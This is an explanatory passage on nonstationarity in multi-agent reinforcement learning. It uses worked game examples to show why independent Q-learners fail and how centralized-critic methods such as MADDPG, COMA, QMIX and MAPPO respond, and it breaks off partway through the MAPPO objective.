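# Nonstationarity of independent learners in multi-agent reinforcement learning

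## Independent learners and the environment each one faces

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Common examples are warehouse robots, players of board and video games, self-driving cars and automated traders. Most of the field's algorithms come from single-agent reinforcement learning, where one agent acts in a world with fixed rules. The easiest way to reuse them is to give each agent its own copy and let it treat the other agents as part of the world. But the other agents are learning too, and as their behaviour changes, the same action in the same situation starts to bring different results. The proofs that the algorithm will find the best behaviour then no longer apply. Researchers call this the nonstationarity problem.

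### One learner in a fixed world

The standard model of a single learner's environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function giving the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function giving the number the agent receives for that step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent aims to maximize the expected value of its discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight.

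The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected discounted return from taking that action there and following a given policy afterwards. An agent that knew the Q-values of the best policy, usually written Q*, could act optimally by picking the highest-valued action in each state. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates Q* from experience alone, without knowing the transition or reward function. The agent keeps a table with one entry per state and action. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it changes one entry:

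Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · maxᵦ Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

The index b runs over the actions available in the next state. The bracket is the gap between a new estimate and the old table entry. The new estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action according to the table. The step size α is the fraction of this gap that the update closes.

Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the conditions under which the table converges to Q*. The agent has to try every action in every state infinitely often. The sum of the step sizes must be infinite, so that the updates can overcome a bad starting value, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that the noise dies away. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … meets both step-size requirements. A constant step size doesn't, because the sum of its squares is infinite, but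 practitioners commonly use one anyway because schedules that meet both requirements can be very slow.

The transition probabilities and rewards must also stay the same over time, a condition that lists like this tend to leave out because the definition of an MDP already contains it. An environment with this property is stationary, and other learning agents make it nonstationary. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) singles out stationarity as the key assumption behind MDPs.

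A single Q-learner already faces a milder problem. Its update target depends on other entries of the table, which are themselves changing. In a fixed MDP, however, Q* depends only on the MDP, not on what the agent does while learning, and Q-learning can converge to it under almost any behavior that keeps trying every action in every state. When other agents learn, Q* changes as well as the estimates.

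Actor-critic methods and replay buffers are both common in the field. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, describe actor-critic methods as two processes that run side by side. The actor is the policy and picks the actions, while the critic estimates their value and so guides the actor's updates. A replay buffer stores past experience, which an agent samples to learn from again. Reusing old samples is harmless as long as they still describe the current environment, as they do when the environment is stationary.

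### Several learners in one game

The multi-agent counterpart of the MDP is the stochastic game, also called a Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. The next state and each agent's reward depend on the current state and the joint action, which is the list of actions all agents take at that step. Each agent has its own reward function, and these functions may agree, conflict or do some of both.

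The best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, so "optimal" loses its simple meaning. The most common substitute is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019) note in their survey of the theory, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, that every stochastic game with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards has at least one such equilibrium. A game may have several equilibria, in which case the agents also have to end up at the same one.

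Training a single central learner to choose the joint action could avoid the difficulty, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Three agents with six actions each have 216 joint actions. A central learner also needs a way to combine all the agents' rewards into one number. It must be able to communicate with every agent when they act, which may not be possible if the agents are physically scattered.

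An independent learner uses none of this. It runs a single-agent algorithm on its own observations, actions and rewards, and treats every other agent as part of its environment. Albrecht and colleagues credit the approach to Ming Tan, who compared independent agents with cooperating ones in 1993, and to Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier, who studied the dynamics of such learners in cooperative games in 1998. In independent Q-learning, the single-agent algorithm is Q-learning, and each agent applies the update above to its own table, indexed by its own actions only.

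Independent learning can work very well. Albrecht and colleagues compared independent Q-learning with a central Q-learner on a small foraging task, in which two agents on an 11-by-11 grid collect two items, one of which both agents must lift together. In each state, the central learner had 36 joint actions to explore, while each independent learner had six actions. Over 50 training runs, the independent learners improved faster, and both methods learned the optimal joint behaviour. An algorithm can therefore converge even after losing its convergence guarantee. How much the missing guarantee matters depends on the game and on how the agents' changes affect one another.

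### Averaging the others into the world

The phrase "part of the environment" has an exact meaning. Take one learner and, for simplicity, one partner (with several, read b below as the list of all their actions). Write T(s′ | s, a, b) for the game's transition function and R(s, a, b) for the learner's reward when it plays a and the partner plays b. Let the partner follow a fixed policy μ(b | s). The learner does not choose b and cannot condition on it, so what it experiences is an average over the partner's choices:

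P(s′ | s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a, b) μ(b | s)

r(s, a) = Σ R(s, a, b) μ(b | s)

Both sums run over b. P and r depend only on the state and the learner's own action, so they define a single-agent MDP, called the induced MDP.

*Reinforcing the World's Edge* (Malenfant, 2026) proves that, for any policy the learner might use, including one that remembers its own past states and actions, the induced MDP and the full game give the same probability to every sequence of states and own actions, and the same expected return. The proof is by induction on the steps of an episode. Both processes start from the same distribution over initial states. If they agree on the probability of every history up to some step, the learner's policy gives the same probabilities for its next action in both, and averaging over the partner's choice gives exactly P for the next state, so they also agree one step later. The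 same averaging turns R into r at every step, so the expected returns match.

The induced MDP matches the learner's rewards only in expectation. If a partner coordinates with the learner four times in five, the learner receives a reward of 1 or 0 each time, while the induced MDP always gives 0.8. For an algorithm that estimates averages, this difference adds noise but doesn't matter in the long run.

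The result requires that the partner's policy depend only on the current state and stay fixed within an episode. If the partner remembers earlier moves or learns mid-episode, the state must include that memory for the argument to hold, and the learner may be unable to observe it. Textbook independent Q-learning updates after every step, so when episodes last longer than one step, the MDP induced by a learning partner reflects the partner's policy only at one moment. If the partner updates only between episodes, the induced MDP is exact for each episode.

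Under those conditions, a learner with a fixed partner faces a stationary MDP, and Q-learning converges under the usual requirements. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues also conclude that single-agent algorithms suffice if the other agents do not learn.

When the partner changes its policy from μ, the game's T and R stay the same, but P and r depend on μ, so the learner faces a different MDP with a different Q*. As the partner keeps updating, the learner's experience comes from a sequence of MDPs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving (2025)* points out that an agent's expected return can change even when its own policy is fixed.

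Malenfant also bounds how much the induced MDP can change in one update. Let D be the largest change in the partner's behaviour in any state, measured as half the sum of the absolute changes in its action probabilities. For any state and action, the next-state probabilities then change by at most 2D in total, and the expected reward changes by at most 2D times the largest possible reward. If several partners act independently, D for their joint behaviour is at most the sum of their individual values. The environment therefore drifts slowly when a single partner has a small learning rate, but it can drift quickly when there are many partners, even if each changes only a little.

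### A partner that changes its mind

A minimal example has two agents and two actions, A and B. Each agent earns 1 if both choose the same action and 0 otherwise. The game has one state and every episode lasts one step, so the update has no discounted term and becomes Q(a) ← Q(a) + α [ r − Q(a) ].

Suppose that the partner plays A with probability 0.8. In the induced MDP, A is worth 0.8 and B is worth 0.2. A learner that has estimated both values correctly plays A. Then the partner updates, and from now on it plays A with probability 0.3. The true values become 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B. Matching still pays 1 and failing to match still pays nothing. (D here is 0.5, so Malenfant's bound allows the expected rewards to shift by up to 1; they shift by 0.5.)

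The learner's table still holds the old estimates. With a step size of 0.1, each update moves an estimate, on average, a tenth of the way to the action's new value, so after n updates of each action the expected estimates are 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ for A and 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ for B.

| Updates of each action | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.200 | A |
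| 4 | 0.628 | 0.372 | A |
| 8 | 0.515 | 0.485 | A |
| 9 | 0.494 | 0.506 | B |
| 20 | 0.361 | 0.639 | B |

The preference flips once 0.9ⁿ falls below 0.4, at the ninth update. In a single run the rewards are ones and zeros, so the flip can come earlier or later.

Nine updates of each action is also an optimistic count, because it assumes that the learner keeps trying both. A typical Q-learner plays its preferred action most of the time and picks at random only occasionally. If it picks at random in one episode out of ten, it tries B in about one out of twenty. The estimate for A then falls to nearly 0.3 long before the learner has tried B many times, and the estimate for B has to rise from 0.2 to just above that. If each update uses the average reward, this takes three tries of B, or roughly sixty episodes, during which the learner earns about 0.32 per episode instead of the 0.7 it could have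 earned.

The step sizes that the convergence theorem requires for a fixed environment make a learner much slower to adapt to a changing one. With the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, each estimate is the plain average of every reward the action has ever produced, so old rewards count as much as new ones. If the learner had tried each action 1,000 times before the partner changed, it would need more than 1,500 further tries of each before B overtook A. A constant step size violates the theorem's conditions but adapts much faster here, because it gradually reduces the weight of old rewards.

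So far the partner has changed its policy once and then kept it fixed. If the partner is also an independent learner, the learner's switch from A to B changes the partner's induced MDP, and the partner's response changes the learner's again. In this game, these changes move both agents towards the same action. With other payoffs, the agents can keep adapting to each other without settling.

The literature offers four competing views of what to do about this. The first is that training should show each learner the others' actions, so that averaging no longer hides changes in their behaviour. The second is that independent learners can be made to work, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning (2026)* observes that they often do surprisingly well already when the agents are alike, share parameters and receive frequent rewards. A third, more pessimistic view is that the obstacle is the game itself, since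 in some games broad families of learning rules fail to reach an equilibrium however well each agent tracks its surroundings. The fourth is that the world as a whole, including the co-learners, follows fixed laws, and that the learner goes wrong because its model of the world cannot represent other agents that learn.

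## How independent Q-learning fails

Outside easy cases like the matching game, independent Q-learning can settle on a joint action much worse than the best one, or never settle. Changes in the partners' behavior are only part of the cause.

### Settling on a poor joint action

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, ran pairs of Q-learners on small repeated games in which both agents always receive the same reward. When the agents earned 10 for matching and 0 otherwise, independent learners coordinated within a few dozen rounds. The climbing game is harder. One agent picks the row, the other picks the column, and both receive the number in the cell:

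| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best joint action is (a, a), worth 11. The joint action (b, b), worth 7, is also a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that switches to another action while the other agent keeps playing b gets at most 6.

Claus and Boutilier's learners choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/T), a rule called Boltzmann exploration. In this game the temperature T starts at 10,000, which makes the choices almost uniformly random. It then falls, and play shifts towards the action with the highest estimate. An independent learner has only three Q-values here, one for each of its own actions, and in the early rounds each of them approaches the average payoff of that action against a random partner:

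| Action | Row player | Column player |
|---|---|---|
| a | (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 = −6.3 | (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 = −6.3 |
| b | (−30 + 7 + 6) / 3 = −5.7 | (−30 + 7 + 0) / 3 = −7.7 |
| c | (0 + 0 + 5) / 3 = 1.7 | (0 + 6 + 5) / 3 = 3.7 |

Both agents therefore move to c and away from a, the action that could earn them 11. Their estimates are correct. Against a partner that picks at random, a is worth −6.3 because the −30 outweighs the 11. If the column player split its other choices evenly between b and c, it would have to choose a more than 61% of the time for a to become the row player's best action. But the column player is moving away from a for the same reason.

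The joint action (c, c) gives a reward of 5 and is not an equilibrium. Once the column player mostly plays c, the row player finds that b gives 6 and switches. The column player then finds that b gives 7 and also switches, and they stay at (b, b). The agents follow this path in the run of about 2,500 rounds that Claus and Boutilier plot. To move from (b, b) to (a, a), both agents would have to try a together often enough to change each other's estimates, because an agent that tries a alone gets −30. If the partner plays only a and b, the row player's best reply is a only when the partner plays a more than 73% of the time. For the column player, the threshold is 77%. Below these thresholds, c has a higher expected reward than a.

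Claus and Boutilier give an informal argument for a theorem that, in cooperative repeated games, the probability of independent learners playing an equilibrium approaches 1 if the usual step-size conditions hold, every action keeps a positive probability and exploration decreases to zero. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach. Claus and Boutilier also doubt its practical value in complicated games, because each move towards an equilibrium takes longer than the last as exploration fades.

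Their other example, the penalty game, has two best joint actions and a penalty k, zero or negative, for mixing them up:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **b** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **c** | k | 0 | 10 |

Against a partner that acts at random, actions a and c each have an average reward of (10 + k)/3, while b has an average reward of 2/3. The safe action b therefore looks best when k is below −8. At k = −100, a and c average −30, and Claus and Boutilier conclude that the learners are virtually certain to settle on (b, b), which has a reward of 2.

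That conclusion depends on how the agents explore. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, ran plain independent Q-learning 500 times on each game after tuning the exploration schedule for the best result. The agents found a best joint action in 97% of trials with k = −100, but in only 16% of trials in the climbing game. The 97% result is fragile, since changing one parameter of the schedule could turn success into failure.

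Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that see their partner's actions. These joint-action learners keep a value estimate for each joint action and count how often the partner has chosen each of its actions. In the penalty game, they can have an accurate estimate of the payoff of 10 and still settle on the payoff of 2, because they choose actions by expected value against the partner's past behaviour. This ranks the actions in nearly the same way as an independent learner's averages. The extra information helps only if the agents explore differently, for instance by giving more weight to each action's best possible payoff.

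### Chasing each other in rock-paper-scissors

When agents' interests conflict, their policies may never settle. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) uses rock-paper-scissors as an example. If one agent favours paper, the other learns to play scissors, so the first learns to play rock, and so on.

The only equilibrium is for both agents to play each action a third of the time. Against a partner that does this, all three actions are worth 0, so a Q-learner has no incentive to stay at this mixture rather than move to another. As soon as either agent deviates from it, the other can exploit the deviation.

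In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) simulates two agents learning rock-paper-scissors by multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.1. Under this rule, each agent adds up what every action would have earned so far and plays an action with a probability that grows exponentially with its total. The agents start near the equilibrium, which is uniform play. One plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the other with 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25. Their distance from equilibrium, measured as the sum of their Kullback-Leibler divergences from uniform play, starts at 0.036 and reaches 1.202 after 2,000 steps. The maximum, with each agent playing a single action, would be about 2.2. The first agent's probability of playing rock falls from 0.40 to 0.138.

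Meanwhile, Garrido-Merchán notes, the return stays at zero. This holds for the average over many rounds. In a single round, the expected payoff can differ slightly from zero because the two policies differ (the first agent starts at −0.0125), but gains and losses roughly cancel as the policies circle each other. The reward curve therefore looks flat, which in single-agent training usually means that learning has finished.

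Q-learning is closely related to multiplicative weights. Garrido-Merchán cites a result for Q-learners that use Boltzmann exploration at a constant temperature. In the limit of very small steps, their policies follow the same equation that produces the cycling, plus a term that pulls them towards uniform play. The temperature sets the strength of this pull relative to the cycling. The result is exact for a variant that updates all action values at every step and approximate for ordinary Q-learning. A Q-learner that explores a lot can therefore keep playing each action about a third of the time. As its exploration fades, the pull weakens and the cycling dominates.

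The agents' behaviour also depends on the step size. In a simulation with very small steps and no pull towards uniform play, Garrido-Merchán found that the policy went round a closed loop. After 50,000 steps, the product of its three probabilities had moved only from 0.0350 to 0.034995. Each larger step overshoots the loop a little, so the agents spiral outwards.

### Learning from partners that no longer exist

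Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes in the state and outputs the Q-values. It normally trains on random samples from a replay buffer, because consecutive steps are too similar to train on directly. But when an agent's partners are also learning, a stored step records the result of an action under the policies the partners had at the time. As Garrido-Merchán puts it, the joint policy that generated the data no longer exists.

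In the earlier matching game, the partner plays A with probability 0.8 and then changes to 0.3. Suppose the learner estimates each action's value as the average over a buffer of the last 10,000 steps. When a fraction f of the buffer comes from after the change, the estimate is 0.8 − 0.5f for A and 0.2 + 0.5f for B. The learner prefers B only once f exceeds 0.6, which takes 6,000 steps, compared with about 60 for the learner without a buffer. If the partner changes again within those 6,000 steps, the learner may be acting on an average over several partner policies that it will not face again.

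The stored data would need to be corrected for changes in the partners' policies to stay useful, but an independent learner does not know those policies. Papoudakis and colleagues report that a 2017 method for reweighting old samples considerably improved independent Q-learning on one task in the video game StarCraft.

Dropping the replay buffer can make learning less stable. *Analysis of Independent Learning in Network Agents* (Tayeen, Biswal and colleagues, 2022) trained independent deep Q-learners as routers in a simulated computer network with 11 nodes. Each learning router chose which of two links to send packets along, and its reward was lower when packets had longer round-trip times or were retransmitted. Without a buffer, one router's reward per episode swung widely. With a buffer, it varied less but did not rise as training went on. Tayeen and colleagues think the buffer slowed the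 router's reaction to changes. The experiment illustrates this trade-off more than it proves it, because the curves come from a single router and the network is also hard to learn for other reasons, such as delayed rewards.

### Five difficulties, and how many of them are drift

Matignon and colleagues list five reasons why independent learners fail to coordinate in fully cooperative games. To see which of them come from drift, imagine that the partners stopped changing their policies:

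| Difficulty | What happens | With partners that hold still |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto-selection | Several best joint actions exist, and mixing them pays less | Still there in the payoffs, though a learner can match a fixed partner |
| Non-stationarity | The partners' policies change, and so does the value of each action | Gone |
| Stochasticity | Rewards are random, so the learner can't tell bad luck from a change in a partner | Rewards stay random, but averaging deals with the noise |
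| Alter-exploration | The partners' random tries bring penalties that count against the learner's own action | Steady noise if the partners keep exploring at a fixed rate |
| Shadowed equilibrium | Penalties next to a good joint action drag down its average, so a safer one looks better | Unchanged |

Alter-exploration, the random exploration of the other agents, can act as either noise or drift. If each agent picks at random 10% of the time, the chance that at least one agent does so in a given round is 19% with two agents and 65% with ten. At a constant rate, this exploration is part of a stationary induced MDP, and the learner can estimate its values correctly, but they are the values of playing with partners who sometimes act at random. In the climbing game, if the column player prefers a but picks at random more than 58% of the time, the row player's expected payoff is higher for c than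 for a. As exploration decays, the partners' overall behaviour changes, so the noise becomes drift.

Independent learners can miss a shadowed equilibrium even when neither faces a changing environment. Suppose the agents in the climbing game take turns, each learning until its values are exact while the other keeps its policy fixed. If the column player starts by picking at random, the row player correctly learns c, and the column player then learns c in response. The row player next moves to b for a payoff of 6, the column player follows for 7, and neither can improve by changing its action alone. Claus and Boutilier observed the same path when both agents learned at once. If each agent had changed its policy more slowly, the other's estimates would have been better, but the pair would have ended up at the same actions.

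Taking turns learning solves only part of the problem of choosing among equilibria. When two joint actions are equally good, agents must pick the same one, even if they already know the whole payoff table. Taking turns makes this easy because the second agent can match the first. But it doesn't lead them to the better of two unequal equilibria. In the penalty game, a learner whose partner always plays b earns 2 by playing b and 0 with any other action, so it learns b even though a better equilibrium exists.

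Taking turns to learn does not help in rock-paper-scissors either. The list leaves this game out because it covers only games with a shared reward. If one agent fixes rock, the other learns paper, the first then learns scissors, and the cycle continues, even though each agent finds the best reply to a fixed opponent every time. An algorithm that tracked its opponent perfectly would remove the lag, but to end the cycle it would still have to do something other than play the best reply.

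### Telling drift from other causes

Several of these failures can produce a low or flat reward curve. A more informative check is to freeze the partners' policies and let one agent keep learning. If its reward rises, it had not yet adapted to its partners. In the climbing game, an agent whose partner is frozen at b gains nothing, because its reward of 7 is already the most it can get. In Garrido-Merchán's rock-paper-scissors run, an opponent facing the first agent's starting policy could gain 0.15 per round by always playing paper, which wins 40% of the time and loses 25%. The largest gain available against a fixed policy is called its exploitability, and Garrido-Merchán recommends it over the return in zero-sum games. Measuring it in a large game requires training an extra agent for the test. A gain of zero doesn't mean that the outcome is good, because neither agent gains at (b, b) either.

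Tayeen and colleagues first trained an agent in only one router, N3, while every other router already forwarded packets along its best link. They then trained agents in N3 and a neighbouring router, N9, at the same time. N3's reward was lower and fluctuated more when both learned, though the paper shows this only in a plot. The comparison's strength is that it keeps the network and N3's algorithm the same. But it replaces a neighbour that routes well with one that changes its policy and routes badly while it learns, so the bad routing alone could explain the lower reward. A third run, with N9 frozen at one of its half-trained policies, would have separated the effect of bad routing from the effect of a changing policy.

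Factors other than drift may explain why these learners do worse than a simple rule. A fixed rule that uses the link with the shortest delay achieved 10–36% higher throughput than learning agents in four routers, depending on the traffic. Tayeen and colleagues also point to delayed rewards, routers that cannot see congestion further along the path, and poor generalization from training.

Drift can also mislead researchers trying to measure how agents influence each other. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, examined transfer entropy, which measures how much one agent's last action helps predict a second agent's next action beyond what the second agent's own last action reveals. To decide whether a value is significant, researchers often shuffle the first agent's actions many times and check whether the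 real order gives a higher value than at least 95% of the shuffles. Papadopoulos and Psannis applied this test to pairs of agents from separate training runs. These agents had never interacted, so every positive result was false, and a sound test should give a positive result for about 5% of the pairs.

Over full runs of 12,000 rounds, the test came out positive for all 2,000 pairs in a public goods game, where agents choose whether to contribute to a common pot, and for 1,999 of 2,000 in a coordination game. The agents explored less as training went on, so one agent's action indicates how far training has got, which helps predict the other agent's action. Shuffling removes this information, so the real order stands out from the shuffled ones. When Papadopoulos and Psannis used only the last 4,000 rounds, after exploration had reached its minimum, the positive rates fell to 3.05% in the public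 goods game and 11.8% in the coordination game.

They then varied the exploration schedule in the public goods game, for tabular and for deep Q-learners:

| Learner | Exploration | Positive over the full run | Positive over the last 4,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | Decaying | 100% | 2.2% |
| Tabular | Constant | 23.5% | 3.3% |
| Deep | Decaying | 100% | 1.5% |
| Deep | Constant | 44.0% | Not run |

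When exploration is constant, an agent's behaviour drifts only because it is learning, and this drift produced between five and nine times the expected number of false positives. The figure for deep learners is rough, since it rests on 200 pairs and varied widely between seeds, with one seed at 100%. Each tabular run paired one Q-learner with an opponent that always defected, so the learner's environment was stationary and its behaviour drifted as it settled down, not in response to another learner. The same drift would have made the environment nonstationary for any partner learning alongside it.

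Papadopoulos and Psannis also tested what happens when the opponents learn, replacing the single learner with four in the same game, on the same schedule, and again examining the last 4,000 rounds. With one learner, 95.7% of the agents' action sequences passed a standard stationarity test, but with four only 43.7% did. Part of the drop may reflect a larger game that takes longer to learn, but exploration was constant by then, so the schedule cannot explain the drop. False positives rose from 3.05% to 8.20%. Shuffling actions only within short blocks of training time, which had earlier brought the rate to about 5% in both games, now left it at 9.80%.

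## Centralized critics that see every agent's action during training

When the partner in the matching game changed its behaviour, the payoff of each joint action stayed the same, so a learner with one estimate per joint action would not have had to relearn anything. Agents usually train in a simulator, where an algorithm can record what every agent did and use it to estimate values. After training, each agent acts using a policy that needs only its own observations. Researchers call this centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE).

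### The joint-action identity

Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, gave the best-known argument for it. For any two sets of policies π₁, …, πₙ and π′₁, …, π′ₙ,

P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ, π₁, …, πₙ) = P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) = P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ, π′₁, …, π′ₙ)

The policies affect the next state only through the actions they produce, so once every agent's action is given, the policies provide no further information about the next state. The middle term is the game's transition function T. An independent learner observes only its own action, so it faces the changing induced MDP instead.

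Conditioning on every agent's action matters most for replayed experience. Suppose a buffer holds a round of the matching game in which the learner played A, the partner played B and both earned 0. An independent learner stores this as "A earned 0", which may be misleading once the partner's policy changes. If the buffer also stores the partner's action, the record becomes "A with B earned 0", which stays true however the policies change.

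A Q-learner can't easily use such records. It acts by picking the action with the highest Q-value, and it can't do that if the Q-values depend on its partners' current actions, which it doesn't observe. Actor-critic methods avoid this problem because they discard the critic after training and keep only the actor. The actor receives the agent's own observations, but the critic can receive any information available during training. A centralized critic receives all agents' actions, and often the full state as well.

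### One training step of MADDPG

Lowe and colleagues called their algorithm multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG). Each agent i has an actor πᵢ, a neural network with parameters θᵢ that turns the agent's observation oᵢ into a single action, such as a direction and speed of movement. Each agent also has its own critic Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ), where x contains at least the observations of all agents. Each critic estimates only its own agent's return, so the algorithm can be used when the agents' rewards conflict.

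The critic learns towards the target

y = rᵢ + γ · Q̄ᵢ(x′, a′₁, …, a′ₙ), with a′ⱼ = π̄ⱼ(o′ⱼ) for every agent j

The bars mark copies of the networks that change slowly, which steadies the target. The actor follows the gradient

∇θᵢ J ≈ average of ∇θᵢ πᵢ(oᵢ) · ∇aᵢ Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ), evaluated at aᵢ = πᵢ(oᵢ)

The average runs over stored steps. The second factor is the direction in which agent i's action would have to move to raise the critic's value, and the first translates that direction into a change of the actor's parameters. A training step goes as follows:

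1. Every agent acts on its own observation, with some random noise for exploration. The algorithm stores x, all the actions, all the rewards and the next x′ in a replay buffer.
2. For agent i, the algorithm draws a batch of stored steps. In each one, the copied actors of all agents choose the next actions, and the copied critic values them. This gives y.
3. The algorithm changes Qᵢ to reduce the squared gap between y and the critic's value for the stored actions.
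4. It replaces agent i's stored action with the one its current actor would choose, keeps the other agents' stored actions, and moves θᵢ along the gradient.
5. After repeating this for every agent, it moves each copy a small part of the way towards its current network (1% in the experiments).

Suppose that in one stored step with two agents, agent 1 earned a reward of 1 and the copied critic gives the next joint action a value of 4. With the discount of 0.95 that Lowe and colleagues used, the target is 1 + 0.95 × 4 = 4.8. If the critic currently gives the stored joint action a value of 4, the update raises that estimate towards 4.8. The actor step then uses the slope of the critic's value with respect to agent 1's action, with agent 2's stored action held fixed. If a slightly larger action from agent 1 would raise the value, agent 1's actor shifts towards larger actions.

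Step 2 requires the other agents' policies. Lowe and colleagues consider this a mild requirement in simulation, but they also tested agents that learned models of one another's policies from observed actions. In the test task, a speaker knew which of three landmarks was the goal and a listener had to go there. The speaker's model of the listener was fairly inaccurate, yet the agents succeeded as often as agents given the true policies.

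The speaker's problem also shows why the partners' actions matter. If the speaker sends the right signal and the listener goes the wrong way, both lose reward, and an independent speaker learns to avoid the right signal. Lowe and colleagues suspect that this inconsistent feedback is a main reason why independent methods failed on this task. A critic that receives the listener's movement can attribute the lost reward to that movement. MADDPG's listener reached the goal in 84.0% of episodes, compared with 32.0% for the single-agent algorithm it is based on.

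A weakness of step 4 is that the actor learns to respond to its partners' stored actions, which may come from policies they no longer use. In the earlier example of a 10,000-step buffer, even a critic with exact values for every payoff would keep pushing the actor towards A for 6,000 steps after the partner's change, as long as an independent learner with that buffer takes to switch. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, describes FACMAC, a 2021 successor that draws the partners' actions from their current policies. In the example, its actor would turn to B at once.

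### Sharing out a team reward

When all agents receive the same reward, each one has to work out how much its own action contributed. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) addressed this in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, usually shortened to COMA. One centralized critic estimates Q(s, a) for the joint action a, and each agent's actor learns from an advantage:

Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ | hᵢ) · Q(s, a₋ᵢ, a′ᵢ)

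The sum runs over agent i's possible actions a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ are the other agents' actions, and hᵢ is the history of agent i's own observations and actions. The subtracted term, called the counterfactual baseline, is the team's expected value if agent i resampled its action from its policy while the other agents' actions stayed fixed.

If both agents choose uniformly at random in the climbing game, the row player may pick c while the column player picks b, and both receive 0. When the column player picks b, the row player's three actions are worth −30, 7 and 0, which average −7.7, so the advantage of c is 0 − (−7.7) = 7.7. When the row player picks c, the column player's three actions are worth 0, 0 and 5, which average 1.7, so the advantage of b is −1.7. The row player therefore becomes more likely to repeat c and the column player less likely to repeat b, although both received the same reward.

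The baseline doesn't bias the gradient because, for given actions of the other agents, it doesn't depend on agent i's action. Its expected contribution is the baseline times the sum of the gradients of agent i's action probabilities, and this sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. To reduce computation, the critic network takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs one value for each of agent i's actions, so one pass computes every term in the formula.

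Better credit assignment does not solve the climbing game, however. If we average the row player's advantages over a column player that picks at random, we get −2.9 for a, −2.2 for b and 5.1 for c. COMA therefore pushes the row player towards c, as independent Q-learning does, because the actor still learns to respond to its partner's current policy.

### Joint actions multiply with the number of agents

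The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, which is a problem for a centralized critic as well as for a central learner. Ten agents with six actions each have about 60 million joint actions. Lowe and colleagues point out that the input to their critic grows only linearly with the number of agents, since ten agents' actions fit into 60 numbers. But the critic must still estimate values for all 60 million combinations, and training covers only a small fraction of them, so it depends on the network generalizing well to the rest.

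The actors' learning signal can also weaken as the number of agents grows. Lowe and colleagues analyse a game in which N agents each choose between two actions at random and receive a reward only if all of them choose action 1. A sample is informative to a simple policy-gradient learner only if every agent chose action 1, which has probability 0.5ᴺ, or one in 1,024 for ten agents. A perfect centralized critic only doubles that fraction, because COMA's advantage is zero unless the other nine agents all chose action 1, which happens in one sample out of 512.

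Lowe and colleagues suggest one remedy, which is to give the critic information only about agents near the one it evaluates. Amato describes critics that learn which other agents to attend to. Foerster and colleagues listed splitting the critic into smaller parts as future work for large teams, and much of the later research on cooperative games pursued this idea.

Value factorization methods instead train a Q-function for each agent that takes only that agent's own history, and combine these functions during training into an estimate of the team's value. Value decomposition networks (VDN, 2017) add the individual values together. QMIX (2018) passes them through a mixing network whose output never falls when an individual value rises. In both methods, if each agent picks its own highest-valued action, the team gets the joint action with the highest combined value. Ten agents with six actions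 each then need to compare 60 values instead of 60 million, and they can drop the mixing network after training. However, these methods cannot represent some payoff tables. In the matching game, A is better than B if the partner plays A and worse if it plays B, and VDN's closest fit values every joint action at 0.5. Garrido-Merchán stresses that more data cannot correct such an error. QPLEX (2021) can represent a wider range of tables, and Amato counts it among the best-performing CTDE methods.

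### MAPPO and the methods in use now

MAPPO is the multi-agent version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a single-agent algorithm that limits how much a policy changes in one update. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) describes a critic that estimates the value V of a situation when all agents follow their current policies. The critic can receive the full state, the agent's own observation or both, and the paper recommends both. Unlike the critics of MADDPG and COMA, MAPPO's critic receives no actions.

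The joint-action identity therefore does not protect MAPPO's critic, since V already averages over everyone's actions and changes whenever a partner does. MAPPO relies on recent data and small steps instead. It trains on experience from the policies it is about to update, and its actor maximizes

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

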